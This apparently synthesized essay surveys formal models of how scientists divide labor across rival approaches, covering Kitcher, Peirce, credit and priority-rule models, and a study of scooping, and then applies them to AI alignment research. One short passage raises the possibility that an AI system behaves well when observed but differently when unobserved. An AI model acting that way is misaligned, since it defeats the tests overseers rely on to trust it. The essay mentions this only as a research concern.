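# Exploration and exploitation in the division of scientific labor: formal models and what they imply for AI alignment research

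## The problem: how a research community should spread over rival approaches

The division of scientific labor is how researchers in a community distribute themselves across problems and across rival approaches to the same problem. Philosophers of science, economists and organization theorists have built formal models of it. Much of this work examines how choices that make sense for each researcher can leave the community with too many people on one idea.

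Suppose that ten researchers want to cure a disease. Either an infection or a metabolic fault causes it, and the evidence so far favors infection. A researcher working alone would have, say, a 10 percent chance of finding a cure by pursuing the infection idea and a 5 percent chance by pursuing the metabolic one, so each of the ten reasonably picks infection. But their experiments overlap, and once nine people are working on infection, the tenth might add only one percentage point to the chance of a cure. If the tenth worked on the metabolic idea instead, the community would lose that one point and gain five. Because only one of the two causes can be real, the chances of success from the two approaches add up, and the overall chance of a cure would rise by four points.

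This result does not always hold. If the metabolic idea needed a team of six before it yielded anything, a scientist who switched to it alone would waste her time, and the ten might do best to stay together.

Kitcher (1990), a philosopher of science, tells a similar story in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success, so they all use it. But only the toy models could have worked, so the chemists never find the structure. Kitcher credits Thomas Kuhn with posing the general problem in the 1970s and notes that hardly anyone had taken it up since.

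Kitcher also points to real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He thinks chemistry also benefited from Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost all his colleagues had gone over to Lavoisier, even though the theory was wrong. Priestley is the more useful example, because a community that wants to give each theory its last chance has to support some theories that fail. We can't tell from such cases how many holdouts a field can support, because geologists remember du Toit for backing a theory that won, and hardly anyone keeps track of the holdouts whose theories failed.

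### Terms

A research community can assign its members to different *approaches*, or ways of attacking a problem. *Exploitation* is work on the approach that looks best on present evidence. *Exploration* is work on approaches whose value researchers know poorly, partly to learn that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a scientist who has an unsatisfactory treatment for a disease. She can pursue the dominant hypothesis about its causes and hope for better results, or try novel ideas and hope for a breakthrough. Work on an unpopular approach may be daring, but it isn't exploration if everybody can already predict that the approach will fail.

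A *prior belief* is how likely a researcher thinks an approach is to succeed before seeing the next piece of evidence. Two prior beliefs can have the same probability but differ in how firm they are. One researcher may put an approach at 30 percent after a hundred trials, and another may put a different approach at 30 percent on a hunch. One more trial will hardly change the first estimate but may overturn the second, so a trial of the second approach provides more information.

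Whether the lesson is worth the sacrifice depends on the *horizon*, the time or number of trials left in which researchers can use what they learn. A doctor with two patients left to treat has little reason to test an unfamiliar drug if the usual one works tolerably. If two thousand patients remain, the benefit of finding a better drug would far outweigh a few disappointing trials.

*Correlated failure* is the tendency of approaches that share an assumption to fail together. If two approaches each have an even chance of failing and fail independently, both fail a quarter of the time. If both fail exactly when a shared assumption is false, both fail half the time, and the second approach gives the community no protection. Kitcher's model of theory choice is the opposite extreme, in which exactly one of two incompatible theories is true, so a community that works on both is certain to have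 somebody on the right one. Approaches to a practical problem are rarely so neatly opposed, so the number of approaches a field pursues is a poor measure of its protection against failure unless one also knows what they have in common.

### Planner, individual and institution

Writers on the division of scientific labor ask three questions that are easily confused: how researchers should divide themselves among rival approaches for the good of the community, how they will actually do so, and which institutions would make the actual division match the ideal one.

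To judge how researchers should be distributed, modelers imagine a *planner* who assigns them so as to maximize the community's success. Kitcher's version is a "philosopher-monarch" who has complete control of the scientific workforce and judges the merits of theories without error. Given the odds and the goal, one can calculate what the planner would do and use that as a benchmark. In Kitcher's imagined example from 1787, the evidence favors phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 just before noon on April 23. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the two figures, and soon every rational chemist has changed sides. A planner would call this a bad use of chemists, because a small change in the evidence has moved the whole workforce even though the case for keeping people on both theories is as strong as before.

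Kitcher thinks that distinguishing belief from work is only part of the answer. All the chemists could believe the better-supported theory while some of them worked on the other, but a chemist who cares only about reaching the truth herself has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false. The choice begins to look reasonable when she sees herself as one member of a group and accepts that she may have to work on the less promising theory. This requires a demanding kind of altruism, and Kitcher doubts that philosophers have usually meant that by rationality.

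Researchers' choices of method depend on what they want. Kitcher compares high-minded chemists, who all follow the method with the best prospects, with chemists who want a prize. He assumes that if a method succeeds, everybody using it has an equal chance of the prize, and that chance is smaller when more people use the method. Some prize-seekers will therefore leave the favorite for a less likely method with fewer people on it, and their community can end up dividing its labor better than the high-minded one. Kitcher also finds conditions under which nobody gains by leaving and the prize-seekers all stay on the same method, as the high-minded chemists do.

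*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) treats the priority rule, which credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, as an institution for allocating resources among research programs to the greatest benefit of society. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) adds that grants and prestige also lead scientists to divide up a field, and stresses that no one plans the result. A funding agency comes closer to planning than a prize does, but its reviewers, unlike the monarch, make mistakes.

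An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if a planner would put three of the ten medical researchers on the metabolic idea, a funder should not necessarily order three people to work on it, because the funder may have the odds wrong and the researchers may care more about credit than about the funder's wishes. And even when scientists do spread out, they may do so in the wrong proportion.

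Kitcher takes the number of researchers on a problem as given, but a field can divide its researchers well and still have far too few of them. He notes that a society also has to decide how many scientists each field gets and, before that, how much to spend on knowledge at all.

### What the models take as known

The models differ most in how much they let researchers know at the start.

- Some modelers assume that everybody knows the approaches and their odds. Kitcher's model is of this kind, as are the models of races for credit that followed it and simple models of project portfolios, in which a sponsor decides how many projects to run side by side.
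- Others assume that researchers know the approaches but have to discover the odds by trying them. These are *bandit problems*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and the network models in which several such learners share their results.
- In landscape models researchers do not even know the approaches. They move about a simulated terrain in which each point is an approach and the height of the ground is its value. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a landscape that scientists learn only by exploring it. A variant, the NK landscape, covers problems in which the value of one choice depends on others.

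Each family of models offers a different reason for putting people on an approach that looks second best. When the odds are known, the community does it to hedge, and learns nothing new about the odds by doing so. In a bandit problem, the community does it to gather information, because the approach may turn out better than it looks. On a landscape, even an approach that really is inferior can be worth pursuing, because it may lead to something nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who cites "the models" in favor of unpopular research should say which of these reasons applies, because they justify different amounts of it and different stopping points. Hedging can remain useful for as long as the problem is open, whereas the case for gathering information weakens as results accumulate.

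### What a simplified model can establish

These models represent researchers as numbers in an equation or as simulated agents that follow a few rules. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, offer a useful way of sorting what one can learn from such models. A "how-possibly" model shows that something can happen. Their example comes from the philosophy of language. W. V. Quine argued that people could not establish the meanings of words by convention unless they already had a language in which to agree on the convention. Brian Skyrms then built models in which simple learners arrive at meaningful signals with no prior language. One such model, however unrealistic, is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. A "how-potentially" model identifies something that might occur in real communities, which gives people a reason to look for it there.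 Estimating how large an effect is, or how often it occurs, also requires measurements from the world.

A simulation can show that scientists who share their results too freely may abandon the better of two approaches. One such simulation is enough to refute the claim that more communication always helps, but not to establish whether any actual field should worry. Rosenstock and colleagues think a modeling result most deserves follow-up when it survives changes to the model, or when there is good reason to believe that its conditions hold in reality. When they varied the model's parameters, the result about sharing held only where the problem was hard. A more general finding holds in all the models they discuss. A community needs *transient diversity*, a spread of researchers over rival approaches that lasts long enough to find the best one and then ends. This finding doesn't specify how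 many researchers or years are needed.

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, makes similar distinctions for agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules. Such a model can represent a logical possibility, a real-world possibility, or something that actually happens. A new, untested model usually represents only a logical possibility, because its builder knows that one thing can bring about another but not under which conditions. Varying the assumptions narrows down those conditions, but Šešelja warns that this is not enough by itself, because the result may depend on an assumption that nobody has varied. Models that agree can also all be wrong for the same reason. The remaining step is to tie the model to data. Šešelja's example is UrbanSim, which was built from empirical data to guide decisions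 about land use and transport. Most models of science fall far short of that standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists only a few attempts to calibrate or test them, including a landscape model with parameters from publication data.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, hold that nobody should yet treat the results as informative about actual science, and that labeling them "how-possibly" does not change this. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman, whose defense the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, reply in effect that a simulation can serve as a thought experiment, which needs no data to expose a bad argument. Pesonen (2024), in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, develops this second view and describes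 the debate as still active. For anyone deciding where to put researchers, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a thought experiment can show that a consideration exists and which way it pushes, but not whether the right share for the less popular approach is 10 percent or 40.

### Why the question arises for AI alignment

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers follow several agendas at once. Some train systems on human judgments of their answers, some study the computations inside a system to find out what it is doing and why, and some design ways for people to check work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided. No agenda has produced a solution that the field accepts, and researchers disagree about how likely each is to succeed.

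They also do not know how long a finding can still change how developers build and use the most capable systems, and estimates of this horizon vary widely. Other things equal, a shorter horizon favors the approach that looks best now, because it leaves less time to test others. Failures may also be correlated, since agendas that look quite different may all rely on a system behaving in tests as it will behave in use.

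Kitcher's chemists can tell whether an answer is right as soon as they have it, but AI developers may not be able to. A system that behaves well under observation might have the intended aims, or it might behave differently when it is not observed.

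## How many researchers each known approach should get

A planner who already knows the rival approaches and their odds of success only has to decide how many people to put on each. The planner should assign each additional person to the approach where they would do the most good. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who worked for the United States Coast Survey, reached this conclusion in 1879 in a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", which appears in *Volume 7* of his collected papers.

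### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce measured a study's progress by how much it reduced the margin of error around its result. He argued that each reduction costs more than the last and is worth less. For example, he said, a thousand chemists of his day with elaborate equipment could not match the discoveries William Wollaston had made with a few test tubes on a tea tray. Peirce called the ratio of the value of a small improvement to its cost the "economic urgency" of a study. His rule, in a passage headed *Economy of Research*, was to begin with the study that has the greatest economic urgency, continue until its urgency falls to that of starting another, then carry on both until their urgency falls to that of a third.

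Peirce applied this to his measurements of gravity, in which he swung a pendulum first with its heavy end down and then with its heavy end up, and had to divide his time between the two positions. He worked out that, in the absence of certain disturbances, each position should get time in proportion to the distance between the pendulum's support and its center of mass. He also considered how to divide observations between two methods of measuring the same quantity. If the observer can make only a few observations, most of them should use the method whose readings scatter less. With many observations, the division should shift toward the method that scatters more, unless it also has a much larger constant error, because additional readings from the steadier method soon add little.

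Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one can argue that Peirce's Note was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), few people read it until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher took it up in the mid-1970s, although the journal *Operations Research* had reprinted it in 1967. Peirce warned at the end of the Note that his theory assumes investigators want the truth, and that the economics are entirely different if they want personal distinction.

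### Adding researchers one at a time

Kitcher asks Peirce's question about researchers instead of money. Each approach has a *success function*, which gives its chance of success when n researchers work on it. The *marginal return* is the gain in that chance from adding one more researcher. Kitcher requires that the function start at zero, rise as people join, and level off at a ceiling set by the approach's merits. He concedes that adding people doesn't always raise the chance of success. In research that involves watching sensitive animals, for instance, a crowd of observers would disturb the behavior they came to see.

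Suppose that at most one of two approaches, A and B, can work. The probability is 0.6 that A works, 0.3 that B works, and 0.1 that neither does. On a workable approach, n researchers succeed with probability 1 − exp(−kn), where k measures how much each researcher contributes. If k is 0.3, one researcher on a workable approach succeeds 26 percent of the time, and each additional researcher adds about three quarters as much as the previous one. The table shows how many percentage points each researcher adds to the community's chance of success, which is this gain multiplied by the probability that the approach is workable.

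| Researcher on the approach | Gain if added to A | Gain if added to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 2nd | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 3rd | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 4th | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 5th | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 6th | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 7th | 2.6 | 1.3 |

A planner with ten researchers picks the ten largest gains. The first three researchers go to A. The fourth goes to B, where she adds 7.8 points instead of the 6.3 she would add on A, and the rest are assigned alternately to the two approaches. This puts six people on A and four on B, and gives the community a 0.710 chance of success, compared with 0.570 if all ten choose A.

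Most of the benefit comes from the first few people who move. Moving one researcher from A to B raises the chance of success from 0.570 to 0.637, which is nearly half of the possible improvement, and splits of seven and three or five and five come within about a percentage point of the best split. If the planner has the odds backwards, so that B has the 0.6 chance and A the 0.3, the six-and-four split still succeeds with chance 0.670, compared with 0.285 for ten people on A.

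Kitcher, too, assumes that the two approaches can't both work. This simplifies the algebra, and he says he gets similar results without the assumption. If both could work, some of B's successes would duplicate A's.

### A formula for the weaker approach

At the best split, one more researcher must add the same amount on either side, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving somebody. Write pA and pB for the chances that each approach is workable, nA and nB for the numbers of people on them, and N for the total. If we allow fractions of a person, the condition is

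pA · k · exp(−k · nA) = pB · k · exp(−k · nB).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

nA − nB = ln(pA/pB) / k.

The favorite's lead is therefore a fixed number of people, whatever the size of the field. In the example it is 0.693/0.3, or about 2.3 people. Since nA and nB add up to N, the weaker approach's share of the workforce is

1/2 − ln(pA/pB) / (2kN).

This is Kitcher's result, rearranged to show the share. With the example's numbers, the share is 38 percent, or 3.8 people out of ten.

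The formula gives B half the researchers, minus a share that grows with the logarithm of pA/pB and shrinks as kN grows. The product kN measures how much the whole workforce can do. If everybody joined a workable approach, they would succeed with probability 1 − exp(−kN), which is 95 percent when kN is 3. With a workforce that strong, adding people to A soon gains little, so B should get about one researcher in ten even if it is ten times less likely than A to be workable. When kN is smaller than ln(pA/pB), the formula gives a negative number, and B should get nobody.

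If k falls to 0.1, the best split becomes about 8.5 and 1.5. In whole researchers, the best split is eight on A and two on B, which gives a 0.385 chance of success, against 0.379 if everyone works on A. Hedging now adds about half a percentage point, down from 14. A lower k can represent harder problems, less able researchers, or a deadline. If researchers make progress at a steady rate, k is a third as large when they have a third of the time, so a community with less time should concentrate more on the more promising approach, even if its opinion of the two approaches hasn't changed.

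The formula can also mislead in a large field. With a hundred researchers and k at 0.3, the best split is 51 on A and 49 on B. Yet a planner who put only 20 people on B would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point, because 20 people already achieve nearly everything that B allows. A large field therefore doesn't have to give its second-best idea half its people.

### When a few researchers achieve nothing

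In the models so far, the first researcher on an approach always adds the most. Kitcher admits that this may be unrealistic. Each new researcher may add little until the approach has a critical mass of people, then a lot, and then little again as it fills up. Peirce came to a similar view, writing in later notes that in a field of dense ignorance the first additions to knowledge cost more than they bring in.

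Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped curve. If an approach needs m researchers to reach its ceiling, then n of them (up to m) achieve the fraction 3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³ of it. Half the required team gets half of the ceiling, but a quarter of the team gets only 16 percent. Kitcher finds that the best division depends on how m compares with the whole workforce. With ten researchers and the same odds as before:

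- If each approach needs five people, the planner can staff both fully and reach the maximum of 0.9.
- If each needs eight, seven people on A and three on B do best, with a chance of 0.669. Neither approach reaches its ceiling, but the eighth person on A would add so little that she is more useful on B.
- If each needs ten, all ten should work on A, for a chance of 0.6. An even split gives 0.45.
- If each needs twenty, all ten on A succeed with chance 0.30 and an even split with chance 0.14.

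In the last case, Peirce's rule of equalizing returns picks the worst split available. One more person would add the same to either approach when about 2.7 people work on A and 7.3 on B, but the chance of success there is only 0.12. Both approaches are still on the early part of the curve, where each newcomer adds more than the last, so moving people in either direction raises that chance.

A sharp threshold shows this more clearly. In the original example, with k at 0.3, suppose that fewer than six people on an approach achieve nothing. Eleven researchers should then all work on A, which gives a 0.578 chance of success. With twelve, the planner can form two teams of six, which raises the chance to 0.751. No one would find this division by moving people one at a time, so the planner has to compare whole teams. She also has to know roughly where the threshold is. An error about it does far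 more harm than an error about the odds, since putting five people on each approach would give the community no chance of success.

Kitcher uses the same S-shaped curve for the choice between two incompatible theories. He supposes that a community gains u₁ if everybody has worked on the true theory and loses u₁ if everybody has worked on the false one. If it divides its labor, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, but only if the true theory overcomes its current problems and the false one doesn't. Let p be the chance that a true theory, given enough people, overcomes its problems, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true. When there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better if p · u₂ exceeds (q₁ − q₂) · u₁. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 · u₁, so even a low chance of settling the dispute can justify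 a split.

Much of this depends on the penalty for backing the wrong theory. If a community that unanimously pursued a false theory gained nothing, instead of losing u₁, the right-hand side would be 0.51 · u₁, and dividing would be better only if the true theory were likely to be shown correct and the delay did little harm. Kitcher says one can adjust these values to suit the case, so applying his argument elsewhere requires estimating how much harm unanimous error would do there.

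### What researchers would have to know

A planner can use these results only if she knows the success functions. Without a planner, each researcher has to know the functions and also where everyone else is working, since her marginal return from joining an approach depends on how many people are already working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that scientists know either.

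They begin with what the probabilities mean. Chemists who believed in phlogiston had no chance of discovering how burning works, and biologists who thought that DNA carries heredity were right, so the "intrinsic" chance of success was zero for the chemists and one for the biologists. Any probability in between must be somebody's opinion, and opinions differ. Kitcher anticipated this objection and defined the chances relative to what the community currently knows. He answers the charge that his model is unrealistic by saying that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many or too few people are working on a method. His model replaces that rough sense with numbers, just as philosophers do when they assign probabilities to theories. This is a fair defense of using probabilities, but it gives no reason to expect that scientists will agree on them.

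To test how much the two assumptions matter, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 agents choosing between an easier and a harder project. Both projects have the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needs more people to reach it. Each agent's reward is proportional to its marginal contribution, so agents have a reason to join the project where they add most. When all agents have full information, the simulation reproduces the earlier results. In a small community everyone chooses the easier project, and as the community grows, a minority and eventually a majority choose the harder one.

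Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the agents over a square grid, 35 units on a side with opposite edges joined, and let them see only the choices of colleagues within a certain range. With a range of about 24 units, an agent can see everybody. At 12 units or less, most agents work on the easier project, although the harder one should have the majority. Below 7 units, nobody works on the harder project. An agent who sees only a few of the people on the easier project thinks it is short of staff and overestimates how much she would add to it. Real scientists could try to extrapolate from the colleagues they know, but Muldoon and Weisberg point out that people mostly know others who do similar work, and that few scientists could say how many people work in their field.

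Disagreement about the projects did less damage. In another set of runs, every agent could see all the others, but each had her own estimate of how easy the projects were, and these estimates were right on average. The share of agents on the wrong project ranged from 1 percent at the lowest level of disagreement Muldoon and Weisberg tried to 7 percent at the highest. When they made one project much easier, the highest figure rose to almost 12 percent. In communities of 500, the misplaced agents were always on the easier project, but in communities of only 50, about 17 percent of agents wrongly chose the harder one even at the lowest level of disagreement.

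Muldoon and Weisberg consider this a serious failure of the model. The result for 500 agents looks milder when measured by its effect on the chance of success. Under their success function, the best division puts about 290 agents on the harder project, and both projects are then close to their maximum chance of success. Moving 35 agents, or 7 percent, to the easier project lowers the combined chance of success by less than a tenth of one percent. Misplacing that many also required a very wide spread of opinion, as large as the harder project's true easiness value. Abandoning a project does far more harm, and the agents did that only when they could not see what others were doing.

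Agents with both handicaps did worse than agents with either one alone when they could still see much of the community. With a shorter view, between 9 and 5 units, their choices improved again. Restricted sight pushed agents toward the easier project, while some of those who disagreed about the odds overrated the harder one and stayed on it, so the two errors partly canceled. A field couldn't rely on this in practice. It could more easily count how many people work on each approach and publish the result, which would remove restricted sight, the worse handicap, without requiring anyone to agree about the odds.

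Even with full information, the model would not fit every kind of research. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, think it suits races to find one definite answer, such as the structure of DNA or a way to synthesize the cancer drug Taxol. They argue that in most research, one group's discovery gives others something new to work on, and the topic stays open.

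## What the race for credit does to the division of labor

The planner in the running example assigns six of her ten researchers to approach A and four to B. When researchers seeking credit choose for themselves, they come close to that division under some conditions and end up far from it under others.

### Why some prize-seekers leave the favorite

Kitcher likens the prize-seekers on an approach to people holding tickets in the same lottery. One of them gains by moving from A to B if

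PB(nB + 1) / (nB + 1) > PA(nA) / nA,

where PA(n) and PB(n) are the chances that each approach succeeds with n people on it. A division is stable when nobody on either side would gain by moving.

In the example, A is workable with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, and k is 0.3. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5.7 percent chance of the prize. One therefore switches to B, which raises her chance to 7.8 percent. A second follows, raising hers from 6.2 to 6.8 percent. A third would lower hers from 6.8 to 5.9 percent by switching, so she stays on A. The two on B stay there too, because either would have only a 6.2 percent chance if she returned to A as its ninth researcher.

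The prize-seekers settle with eight on A and two on B, which gives the community a 0.681 chance of success. This is well above the 0.570 with everyone on A, but below the planner's 0.710. Too few people leave A, because a prize-seeker counts her whole share of the prize, including the part she takes from her colleagues. The eighth person on A adds 1.9 percentage points to the community's chance of success and would add 4.3 on B, but her own chance of the prize is higher on A.

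In a large field this error does little harm. When both approaches have many people, each will almost certainly succeed if it is workable, so a person's chance of the prize is close to p/n. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers then divide roughly in proportion to the approaches' prospects. In the example, a hundred prize-seekers would split 67 to 33 and the planner would split them 51 to 49, but the difference in the chance of success is negligible. In a field that is small for its problem, the prize may not lead anyone to switch approaches. If k falls to 0.1, each of ten people on A has a 3.8 percent chance of the prize, and the first to switch to the other approach would have a 2.9 percent chance, so all ten stay.

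Kitcher extends the argument to the choice between theories. Suppose scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. If each theory starts with enough people to give it a fair trial, scientists will end up divided between the theories in proportion to the theories' probabilities. If those probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, a hundred ambitious chemists would split almost evenly between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's.

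### Why only the first success should count

Under the priority rule, a scientist who comes second gets no credit, however close she was. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens argues that this rule works especially well where a second success adds little to what society gained from the first. For instance, a second team that works out the structure of a molecule mostly confirms the first team's result.

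A variation on the example shows how the rule changes the division of labor. Suppose A and B can both work, independently of each other, and every researcher on a workable approach makes progress at the same steady rate. Society could give a separate prize for success by each approach, or a single prize to whoever succeeds first by either one.

With two prizes, the researchers again settle at eight and two. With one prize, they compare the chance that only A works (0.42) with the chance that only B works (0.12), because if both work, a researcher has the same chance of being first on either. A's advantage is then 3.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so the single prize draws more people to A.

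If the second success is worthless, the planner should also ignore the case in which both approaches work, and her best division shifts from six and four to seven and three. The single prize therefore moves researchers in the direction that Strevens's argument requires, but in a field of ten it moves too many. The first person to leave A would lower their chance of the prize from 5.7 percent to 4.8 percent, so nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success is 0.570. With two prizes it would be 0.607, close to the planner's 0.611.

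Whether the priority rule improves the division of labor therefore depends on how researchers would divide themselves without it. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated agents earned rewards in proportion to what each added to a project. Under that scheme, two prizes would produce a split of six and four, with one person too few on A, so some extra incentive to join the favorite would help.

### Changing the size of the prize

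In the original example, where at most one approach can work, the prize-seekers settle with eight people on A and two on B. If the community gives 1.6 times as much credit for a success by B, the planner's division of six on A and four on B becomes stable. Each person can then expect about 8.4 percent of the basic prize, and anybody who switched would expect only about 7.5 percent.

Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, generalize this idea. They begin with the complaints that some research questions earn more credit than they deserve and that some researchers get too large a share of it. The second is a version of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren show that each of these apparent faults can make a community more productive. Extra credit for a neglected question draws people to it, as in the example.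 A star who takes most of the credit on a popular question can have a similar effect, because lesser-known colleagues then have more to gain by working on something else. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarizes their main finding as explaining why communities may have to over-reward their key challenges, which self-interested researchers may otherwise leave unsolved.

The amount of output lost to self-interest varies. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), a student report on this model, measures the loss with the price of anarchy, which is the output of the best assignment of researchers divided by the output of the worst stable one. It can reach 2, which means that self-interest can halve a community's output. In the running example it is only 1.04. The report then makes researchers averse to the risk of being scooped, which happens when a rival publishes the same result first. For identical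 researchers, this lowers the worst case to below 1.5, because scooping is more likely on crowded problems and the aversion to it spreads researchers out.

Whoever adjusts the credit needs to know roughly how much to add. In the example, multiplying the credit for B by any factor between about 1.44 and 1.79 makes the six-four split stable. Doubling it produces an even split and a 0.699 chance of success, which is better than leaving credit alone. A factor of 2.5 sends six people to B and lowers the chance to 0.670, which is worse than leaving credit alone. A community that badly overestimates how neglected an approach is can therefore do harm by rewarding it.

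Extra credit may also fail to make researchers switch approaches unless a team can move together. Take the earlier case of twelve researchers, in which fewer than six on an approach achieve nothing. Doubling the credit for B makes two teams of six stable, but if all twelve begin on A, the first to leave can expect no credit, however large the prize. Kitcher noticed this problem and suggested that laboratory directors could solve it by taking their graduate students with them when they change methods. With credit doubled, a laboratory of six would gain by moving to B together, since each member's expected credit would rise from 4.9 to 8.3 percent of the basic prize. With ordinary credit, it would fall to 4.2 percent, so the laboratory would stay on A.

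Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that Kleinberg and Oren also showed that, in a broad range of cases, the credit system has too few adjustable parts to produce the best division of labor. Kleinberg and Oren's model also leaves out time, so it can't represent a society that wants an answer soon or a scientist deciding when to publish.

### Which problems draw a crowd

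A similar difficulty arises when researchers choose among problems of different value, rather than among ways of solving one problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that competing innovators put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, even though these are also the most valuable to society.

Suppose one problem is worth 9 and many others are worth 1 each. One firm is enough to solve any of them, and firms working on the same problem have equal chances of winning its whole value. Nine firms would all work on the big problem, since each could expect 1, as much as it could get elsewhere. Together they would produce 9. If one firm took the big problem and the other eight each took a different small one, they would produce 17. Hopenhayn and Squintani find equally severe waste in their model, where the total value of research is no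 greater than if everybody had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

Competitors make the crowding worse by ignoring the value of leaving a good problem for later, when a researcher who is now busy may be free to take it up. A planner would count this value, but a competitor has no reason to, because somebody else will probably have solved the problem by then. Competition therefore uses up good problems too early and leaves a poorer stock of open ones than a planner would. The Tinbergen Institute's *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), a notice for a talk by Hopenhayn, describes this distortion as new to the literature. An earlier draft by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) attributes it to the fact that nobody owns an unsolved problem.

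Racing firms don't always choose the most valuable work. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race toward easy projects of less value, and that they choose some difficult ones because they can keep more of the proceeds. A policy to correct this would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only the inventions firms do make, so they may fail to steer research well.

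Bergstrom and colleagues look at a scientist who must decide whether to leave her everyday work for a race to solve a famous problem. Entering costs her a fixed amount, F, for learning techniques or equipping a laboratory. While the race lasts, she also gives up the rewards of her usual research. Scientists differ in their "scientific capital", which covers both ability and resources, and one with twice as much capital makes progress twice as fast. The winner gets a prize, V. If h is a scientist's capital and H is the total capital of everyone in the race, including her, her expected payoff is

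(V − dx) · h/H − F,

where d is the difficulty of the problem and x is the value of the ordinary work she gives up, per unit of capital and time.

In their example, three scholars of ancient languages could each try to decipher an inscription. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4, while V is 20, d is 5, x is 1 and F is 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect 6 and Bob 1, and Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them. If Alice and Carol enter instead, Bob would lose slightly by joining. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Bergstrom and colleagues think the first is more plausible, because Carol would lose more than Bob by joining as the third entrant.

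Whether Bob's entry is good for society depends on how urgent the problem is. On these figures, the total payoff is 11 if Alice works alone and 7 if Bob joins her. His entry shortens the expected time to a solution from a half to a third of a time unit, so it is worthwhile only if society values that saving at more than 4. Bob doesn't have to consider this, because he gains 1 by entering however much society values the time saved.

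Using the model, Bergstrom and colleagues also find that publishing partial results can delay the full solution of an important problem. A scientist who can get credit for the easy stages may leave once they are complete, whereas she would have stayed to the end if only a full solution counted. If everybody had to keep working on the problem, sharing partial results would speed up science, as most people assume it does.

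### What being scooped costs

Many models of scientific races assume that the winner takes all the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how scientists divide it, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before they publish it, and the archive keeps it secret until it is published or a year has passed. If one team deposits a structure before another team's version becomes public, the two teams almost certainly worked independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. They could follow losing projects even if those were never published.

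Scooped papers still received 44 percent of the citations that the two competing papers earned between them. A scooped paper got 21 percent fewer citations than it would have as the winner and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. Journal placement accounted for most of the loss in citations. Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices 34 percent fewer.

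Chance did not wholly determine who won, so Hill and Stein adjusted for many differences between winners and losers. For example, teams from top-50 universities made up 28 percent of the winners and 22 percent of the losers. Their main estimates also cover only teams that had already finished their work. Teams that learned of a rival's success earlier often broadened their projects, which took longer but reduced the penalty. The penalty may also differ in fields where two teams rarely produce the same answer.

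Reputation affected the division of credit. A well-known laboratory that scooped an obscure one received 65 percent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46 percent. Kleinberg and Oren think this Matthew effect may sometimes be useful, but the data do not show whether it moved anyone to a more neglected problem.

Scientists choose projects according to what they expect, and the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed were too pessimistic about being scooped. They put the chance of it happening between submission and publication at 27 percent, while the rate estimated from the archive's records was about 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. Only 9 percent of those contacted replied, and the most anxious may have been the most likely to reply. If these fears are typical, though,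 researchers may behave as if the race were closer to winner-take-all than it is.

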